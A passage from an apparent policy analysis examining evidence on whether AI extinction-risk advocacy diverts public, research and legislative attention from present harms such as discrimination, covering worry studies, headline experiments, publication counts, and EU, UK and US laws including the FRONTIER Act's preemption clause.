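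Byrnes's theory about status is also a claim about hidden motives. He says he doesn't think anyone reasons this way explicitly, so the theory is as hard to test as the accusations against companies. And his comparison works better for newspapers, which can assign more reporters to a subject, than for a legislature with a fixed number of days in session.

### Shared demands and real conflicts

The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Several measures that both communities support could reduce risks across that spectrum.

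| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Find out whether hiring software discriminates | Find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon |
| Transparency | Show people what data a system learned from and why it rejected them | Show regulators test results and serious incidents |
| Liability | Compensate people whom a faulty product has injured | Give companies a financial reason to prevent larger accidents |
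| Whistleblower protection | Protect staff who report a deceptive product | Protect staff who report skipped safety tests |

The value of an audit law to the two agendas depends on what auditors must look for. Whistleblower protection more easily serves both, because a legislature can protect employees who report a danger without deciding which dangers matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that many serious risks come from ordinary human failings such as carelessness and malice, which governments can address now. They reject only the conclusion that AI takeover scenarios therefore need little separate work.

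Some conflicts would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. Price wants researchers to work on both kinds of risk, but admits that time and money are limited. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Some people who want to halt development fear that fixing today's faults one at a time will make the public comfortable with the next, more dangerous model. An ethics researcher might approve a system once it stopped discriminating, but these advocates would still oppose building its successor.

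The two agendas also conflict over openness. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, but details that help outsiders find bias could also help someone copy or misuse a dangerous model. Amodei's November proposals, as Hot Air summarises them, would let companies share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. That would be enough for an official inspection, but it would not guarantee access for university researchers or rejected applicants.

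Fully open models make the choice harder because anyone can inspect or misuse them. Dossier accuses both the idealistic and the corporate wings of the safety movement of declaring war on independent open-source developers. The language is exaggerated, but even sincere advocates of limits on open release are asking those developers to give something up.

The communities also disagree about whom governments should consult. Price recommends listening to experts in the technology, while ethics researchers want the people it affects to have a say. After Coxon resigned, Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress. By his account in Mowshowitz's post, about six members came through the room, asking how much time they had and what to do. A specialist in employment discrimination would have given them different answers. Legislators who agree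 to require audits must still decide who will carry them out and which failures to look for.

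## Whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms

The distraction claim assumes that when people pay more attention to one danger, they pay less to another. Psychologists were studying this assumption long before the open letters of 2023, mostly by examining why people's worry about climate change varies from year to year.

### Why one worry might push out another

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that someone who becomes more worried about one threat becomes less worried about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber used this idea to explain why concern about climate change dropped after the attacks of September 2001 and again during the economic collapse of 2008. Grist (2010) similarly reported that in California counties where unemployment had risen, fewer residents chose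 the environment as the most important policy issue. But residents could choose only one issue, so someone who lost a job could switch from the environment to the economy without worrying any less about the environment.

Attention could matter even if worry has no fixed limit. In experiments described by CU Boulder (2020), briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening, and a risk seemed less serious when they weren't attending to it. If people respond to AI risks the same way, news coverage that moves from hiring software to extinction could gradually make hiring software seem less important. Legislatures' time is more strictly limited, because a committee has only so many hearing days. Letters from constituents and opinion polls influence how its members use them.

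It is also plausible that attention to extinction increases attention to present harms, because fear of one threat can spread to another. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of software that screens job applications.

### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test whether a large new worry reduces concern about an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to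 the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the reverse.

Attention to climate change fell much further than worry about it during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and then dropped again.

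In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change too.

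Some evidence still favours Weber's hypothesis. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. The British survey may also have missed a fall in concern caused by the pandemic, because school climate strikes and a new legal commitment to net-zero emissions came between its two rounds and could have raised concern enough to hide the fall.

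These results support the critics of AI safety advocacy more than they first appear to, because the distraction claim is about attention, and attention did fall. But according to the poster, as COVID-19 spread, Twitter users and journalists paid less attention to terrorism and climate change and more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging. Talk of extinction could draw attention to discrimination by hiring software, because both concern AI, or away from it, because a rejected job application has little to do with a superintelligence. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI is a newer concern, so it may be easier to displace.

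### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that directly tested the distraction claim. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. They found all the participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

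In each study, one group of participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

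Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. In Studies 2 and 3, they also judged how likely the problem was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, raising its capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

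| Study | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change in rating | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 | Below 0.005 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | Below 0.005 | 0.051 |
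| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values correct for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, since some would appear significant by chance. After adjustment, only the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant.

The fall in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A natural explanation is that biased hiring software may look trivial straight after a headline about the end of humanity. Study 3 had more participants and did not find the fall again, but it wasn't an exact repeat. Study 2's participants, half of them British, each rated one statement about immediate harms, whereas Study 3's participants were American and rated all the statements.

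In Study 3, rough 95% intervals calculated from the P values put the extinction headlines' effect on the ten-point ratings at −0.1 to 0.4 for capability, −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and −0.2 to 0.4 for impact. So the headlines probably didn't lower any average rating by more than about 0.2 points.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi end their results section by saying only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Elsewhere, they say outright that reading about existential risk does not reduce concern about immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

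Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter or legislator has to choose among them. The first two studies also asked for rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test on the ratings. The control group read nothing, while a newspaper reader who skips an article about extinction may read one about facial recognition instead.

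Experiments on readers cannot show how editors choose front-page stories or how legislators decide which issues to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Searches, followers and campaign messages

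Swoboda and colleagues rejected the distraction argument partly because of data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. He found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were all higher after that spring's coverage of extinction risk than before it, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower.

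ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "copyright" fell by about the same amount, roughly the drop from a topic's median week to its 38th percentile. He treated copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, but he also estimated a small fall of 0.1 standard deviations for "AI ethics" (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24).

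Grunewald called this weak evidence because his model is reliable only if it leaves out nothing that affected both kinds of search. He also warned that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Grunewald's other measures also suggested that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to present harms. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction coverage. But their objections to that coverage also made the news, so some new followers may have been more interested in the dispute than in present harms. Foundations also continued to fund work on those harms. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald noted that grants can take months to arrange, so a change in donors' priorities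 might not have shown up yet.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extinction never held much of the public's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspaper reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, led people to search for it.

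Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand protection from AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth.

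Safety campaigners who followed the foundation's advice would talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. That would draw attention to present harms rather than distract from them, although an ethics researcher might object to campaigners using those harms to recruit people for a different cause.

The test compares messages only with one another, so people may still have cared about the one that scored lowest. It also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's warnings. Because coverage was so heavy in September 2026, that month offers a better test than 2023 did. A researcher could check whether searches for deepfakes, facial recognition and hiring discrimination made up a smaller share of all AI searches than usual that month, and whether that share recovered afterwards.

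Overall, the evidence on public opinion is against the distraction claim, at least in the short run. People who read about extinction become more worried about it, but their worry about present harms stays about the same.

### The press

Climate coverage shrank during the pandemic but worry about climate change did not, so distraction is more likely in newspapers than in readers' minds. But extinction made up only a small part of AI coverage in the years before 2025. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of English-language news from 27 countries, ranks existential risk fifth of six kinds of AI risk by frequency, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, risks to how people think, and unsafe content. In Europe, existential risk came fourth.

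*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists concentrate on tangible harm to society. Misuse by malicious people was the second most common risk in its sample of articles, and misinformation was more prominent in the news than in academic papers.

Extinction had not taken over AI coverage by 2025, and a subject with a small share of coverage can't have pushed out a large share of other stories. But it may have crowded them out during a few important weeks, such as those after the pause letter, when legislators may have been reading most closely. A ranking over a long period could hide this. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of stories on discrimination and surveillance just before and just after each wave of warnings.

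### Researchers

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who had each written at least two relevant papers. Safety specialists kept to their own field in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics specialists did so in 68.2%.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains, which they treat as a sign that contact between the fields depends on very few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore seems to arise because a few academics write with many others. A better sign of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

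This is evidence that the two fields are separate, but it doesn't show that attention to one reduces attention to the other, because both can grow even if their researchers ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the distraction argument.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined the growth of research on safety and ethics. It used one language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences from their titles and abstracts, then a second to remove papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

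| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers had nearly quadrupled and their share had risen slightly. Any conference space that safety papers took came mostly from other machine-learning research.

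The critics' best figure is Silva's finding that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at machine learning and language conferences in 2025. But the 2020 counts imply that its share that year was at most 4.7%, and probably nearer 3%, because specialist ethics conferences published many of the year's 318 ethics papers. If the share was nearer 3%, it rose to a peak after 2020 before falling, and was still higher in 2025 than in 2020.

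Fear of extinction also probably did not produce most of the growth in safety research. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Almost three-quarters were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, researchers had plenty of reason to study these subjects, whatever they thought about extinction.

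Silva has stronger evidence about what safety research leaves out. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the sorting rules put most work on social bias in the ethics group. Silva therefore also checked the papers' wording, regardless of group, and found that only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

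Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and kept a similar share of ethics research. The publication record therefore doesn't show that the safety field has drawn jobs and grants away from people who study racial harm, though a safety field that ignores racial harm could do so.

The two studies also define safety very differently. Some of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety also appear in Silva's collection. Silva's first sorting labelled only 27% of these as safety, partly because it did not count general work on reliability as safety.

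Together, the studies show that the fields are separate and that safety has grown much faster. To show displacement, a researcher could count how many individual scientists moved from ethics to safety, or trace grants that changed subject. Even then, some of the movement might be due to chatbots rather than warnings about extinction.

### Legislators

The agenda of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 had room for only a few topics. Grunewald counted three of its four roundtables on risk as related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. He saw this as some evidence that attention to existential risk crowds out present harms. But the organisers had said beforehand that national laws and existing international talks were better places to deal with bias and misinformation.

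AI committees in American state legislatures have concentrated on present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared their reports with academic papers on how people interact with computers. Of the committee reports, 61% highlighted discrimination and toxic content and 44% discussed misinformation. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, although 48% of the academic papers did. Counting reports is a rough way to measure attention, but a subject that none of the reports discussed is very unlikely to have reduced their coverage of discrimination.

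The evidence from Congress is less clear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present harms. The other four had broad titles such as "Principles for Regulation", which don't show how senators divided their time between present harms and extinction.

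*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that 597 of 684 federal documents on AI did not cover unfair discrimination at all, and 37 covered it well. These figures don't establish the neglect that critics predicted, because they don't show a decline and many of these documents might leave out discrimination because they are about something else. A comparison with documents from before 2023 would be more useful, especially if it also counted how often officials discussed loss of control.

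The evidence on legislators is mixed. Extreme risks dominated the risk sessions of one prominent summit but were absent from the state committees' reports. Neither a summit nor a committee report binds companies, so the laws legislators later passed are a better guide to whether present harms received less attention as a result.

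## Whether safety laws weakened laws on discrimination, surveillance and work

Several protections against present harms became weaker between 2023 and 2026. The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI, Britain loosened its law on automated decisions, and Colorado replaced the first broad American law against discrimination by AI. The displacement claim is true only if safety advocacy caused losses like these. The relevant evidence is who asked for each change, and whether safety groups traded the protection away or defended it.

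### The European Union

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated uses of AI, banning a few and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or helping the police. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. National governments proposed covering them in 2022, and the European Parliament added its own rules in June 2023, after ChatGPT made the gap obvious. Under the final Act of 2024, every company that supplies such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

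Both communities wanted these rules. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for them. So did the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, who argued in April 2023 that an exemption would let the biggest developers pass responsibility to the firms that use their models. The main opposition came from companies and, in November 2023, from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct.

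Some protections against present harms grew during the same negotiations. Unlike the 2021 draft, the final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. But the draft treated every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk, whereas the final Act lets a company exempt a system that doesn't profile people if the company judges that it poses no significant risk. Deepak P's argument about the word "safe" lacked an example of this kind of loss. Industry wanted the exemption and civil society groups fought it, but it had nothing to do with extinction or general-purpose models. The Parliament also gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, because governments wanted their police to be able to use it.

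The critics' best European evidence came later, with the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. Makers of hiring software and other high-risk systems had been due to start checking their training data for bias, among other duties, that August. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A frontier developer could therefore be fined for a poor risk assessment more than a year before the maker of a biased hiring program had to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The delay was a loss for the ethics agenda, although older laws on discrimination and data protection still applied to the hiring program and the Omnibus added a ban on AI-generated intimate images.

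The best-known requests for delay came from business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, so they didn't propose treating the two differently. That September Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's plans, called for a pause on the high-risk rules in particular, which was closer to the eventual result. The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed its plans.

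None of these people asked for a delay in order to protect rules against catastrophe, but safety advocacy may have contributed to the delay indirectly. The rules for general-purpose models were ready on time partly because the Commission had outside experts write a detailed code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about extinction, led one of the code's working groups. The high-risk rules depended on standards bodies, which worked more slowly. If officials and experts put more effort into the code because they feared catastrophe, that fear helps explain why only the high-risk rules were not ready.

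The code also lost a protection against discrimination. An early draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, that assessment was optional, while weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control stayed on the compulsory list. Watchdog groups blamed lobbying by the large technology companies, which wanted a shorter list. Whatever the cause, the risks that stayed compulsory were mostly those that safety advocates care about. This loss is narrower than the delay, because the code covers only a few developers, but it fits the displacement claim better.

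### Britain

Just before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress helped to organise the letter. The signatories objected that a closed meeting dominated by technology companies would discuss remote risks, while people who could lose a job to an algorithm or face profiling by the police had no say.

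At the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its first plans covered dangerous capabilities and harm to society, including bias. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

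Ministers made this decision days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI, and where both Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to please Washington, though it doesn't prove it. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of the work that safety advocates cared about. Bias researchers lost their place there, though they had only had one because alarm about advanced AI led Sunak to create the institute.

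The institute has never been a regulator, so the change took away no one's legal rights. Employers that use software to discriminate still break the Equality Act 2010. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did reduce protection, but it received much less attention. Britain used to forbid organisations to make important decisions about people by computer alone, with some exceptions. The Act allows most such decisions, as long as the organisation tells the person and lets them contest the result and involve a human. The old restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

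A group of Conservative MPs recommended scrapping the old rule in 2021 as a benefit of leaving the European Union, and the government put a weaker version in a bill in 2022, before the pause letter. Britain also has no law on frontier developers that could have replaced the old rule.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing the ethics agenda has had to a model state law. It would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed it in 2025.

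Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department then challenged the law in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state rewrote the law before any judge had ruled. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

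So protection became weaker after an AI company and the Trump administration pressed for that. Musk, who signed the pause letter, has both warned about extinction and fought a law against discrimination, which makes it hard to treat safety advocates and opponents of regulation as separate groups. But his company did not offer a safety law in exchange, and Colorado's governor had wanted changes long before the lawsuits.

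A critic could cite two decisions by California's Governor Newsom in the autumn of 2025. In September he signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers. Two weeks later he vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. Business groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom called it too broad. If nothing had followed, the two decisions would suggest that he felt free to reject a second AI law that year because he had already signed one.

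In September 2026, however, California adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. The legislature had already passed the safety law and still went on to protect workers. Illinois has also passed both kinds of law. In 2024 it barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and in 2026 it passed SB 315, on transparency in the largest models.

### Attempts to override every state

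The federal attacks on state AI laws began in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on nearly all of them into a budget bill. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* urged senators to remove the moratorium completely, because it "cannot be saved through edits". Safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigned against it too, because it would also have blocked state rules on catastrophic risk.

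The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senators were less united than that margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. A compromise that collapsed shortly before the vote would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety. Supporters of preemption evidently expected to need exceptions, and they offered them first for the causes with the most sympathy in both parties.

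In December 2025, President Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He specifically criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety, and made no similar exception for civil rights. *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, accused the administration of trying to stop states from protecting people, disproportionately Black people, from biased products.

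In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

The administration also opposed safety laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and let whistleblowers sue. It died in the state Senate. If the administration had been using fear of catastrophe to get rid of discrimination laws, it would have had little reason to oppose a modest bill on catastrophic risk in a friendly state.

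Congress had also failed to protect people from biased software before the pause letter appeared. In 2019 Democrats first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess automated decisions for bias, and it has never passed. In 2024 the sponsors of a federal privacy bill did cut its civil rights section to win votes, as the displacement claim describes, but they were trying to satisfy House Republican leaders, not safety groups. The bill failed anyway after civil rights organisations withdrew their support.

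### How a safety law could become the price

The companies that most want preemption and the safety groups that want federal audits have not been able to get either measure alone, but they could agree to support both in Congress.

Suppose 45 senators want to override state AI laws and oppose audits, 30 mainly want audits of frontier models, and 25 mainly want to keep state laws against discrimination but would also vote for audits. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Separately, the override would get 45 votes and the audits 55, so both would fail. A bill that combined them could get 75. The other 25 senators would lose their states' discrimination laws in exchange for audits, although none of the 30 who agreed to the deal wanted discrimination to increase.

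Whether such a bill supports the displacement claim depends on which state laws it overrides. If it overrides only those on catastrophic risk, safety advocates give up their own state laws in exchange for the federal one, but if it overrides all state AI laws, people who face discrimination lose state protections too.

The first serious American attempt at this bargain was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, the draft would have barred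 states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them.

That line between building and using AI is a problem for discrimination law, because a hiring program can become biased during training. A state could still have punished the employer, but it could not have made the developer test the program first. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's own office named two California laws that the draft would have affected. One, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data, much as *Stochastic Parrots* had demanded, and the other concerns watermarks on AI content. The June draft would therefore have displaced laws from the ethics agenda while creating audits for catastrophic risk.

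More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and Common Cause, signed a letter against the draft Obernolte-Trahan bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The letter, Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), predicted that companies would argue in court that almost any state AI law, including those on civil rights, regulates "development". A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case they would have won. A letter from 203 state legislators gave the same warning about lawsuits. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft a disaster that large technology companies were celebrating.

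### What the FRONTIER Act would override

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version of the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The summary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

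Savings clauses still let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. States may also regulate the people and companies that use AI, including through civil rights, privacy and consumer protection law. They may protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

The savings clause lets states regulate users, provided they don't impose duties on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". A law that made developers test hiring software for bias would break this condition, so the savings clause wouldn't protect it. The law would probably stand anyway, because it needs that protection only if the preemption clause covers it, and bias testing is unrelated to that clause's 50-death threshold. A company could still argue that the condition shows Congress intended to preempt such laws, and the state would have to pay lawyers to respond.

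The wording on incidents is looser than the wording on disclosure and audits, because it isn't limited to catastrophic risks. It covers the reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include the "material failure of a safety mitigation". A state law that made developers report errors that injured patients might fall under it. Colorado's original Act made developers tell the attorney general when they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination. A defendant might argue that such discrimination is a safety incident, though most people wouldn't call it one.

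The table applies both versions to some typical state laws. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from the text, which no court has interpreted.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring software | Stands | Stands |
| Employers may not fire people on AI's decision alone | Stands | Stands |
| Developers must publish summaries of training data | Suspended for three years | Probably stands |
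| Developers must test hiring software for bias | Probably suspended | Probably stands, without protection from the savings clause |
| Developers must report errors that injure patients | Probably suspended | Unclear |
| Frontier developers must publish plans for catastrophic risks | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules |

The July bill would mostly replace state safety laws with a federal one. It would not legalise discrimination or affect California's law on firing. The remaining civil rights concern is that courts might read the clause broadly.

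The exchange is also risky for safety advocates. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis by the Canary Institute for AI Policy, points out that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal duties to publish information, the ban on state versions would survive, and frontier developers would have no such duties under either federal or state law. The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, a measure that serves both agendas.

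On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a further revision, which would turn the clause into a "floor". The federal law would then override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This would remove most of the reason to fear the bill, because states could still add stricter duties. But it is unclear from the summary who would decide which of two laws is more protective when one requires more audits and the other requires faster reporting. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November.

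### The positions of safety and civil rights groups

Safety groups did not welcome the June draft's preemption. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said he appreciated the attempt but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the draft traded away civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". They disagreed about the value of the draft's audits, but both wanted states to keep their powers.

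The July bill divided opinion differently. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode thought it was much better than the draft but still had important issues to fix. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office chose these quotations to promote the bill, so they probably make its supporters sound more enthusiastic than they were. Even so, the reservations are about the bill's own subject, and none mentions discrimination or work.

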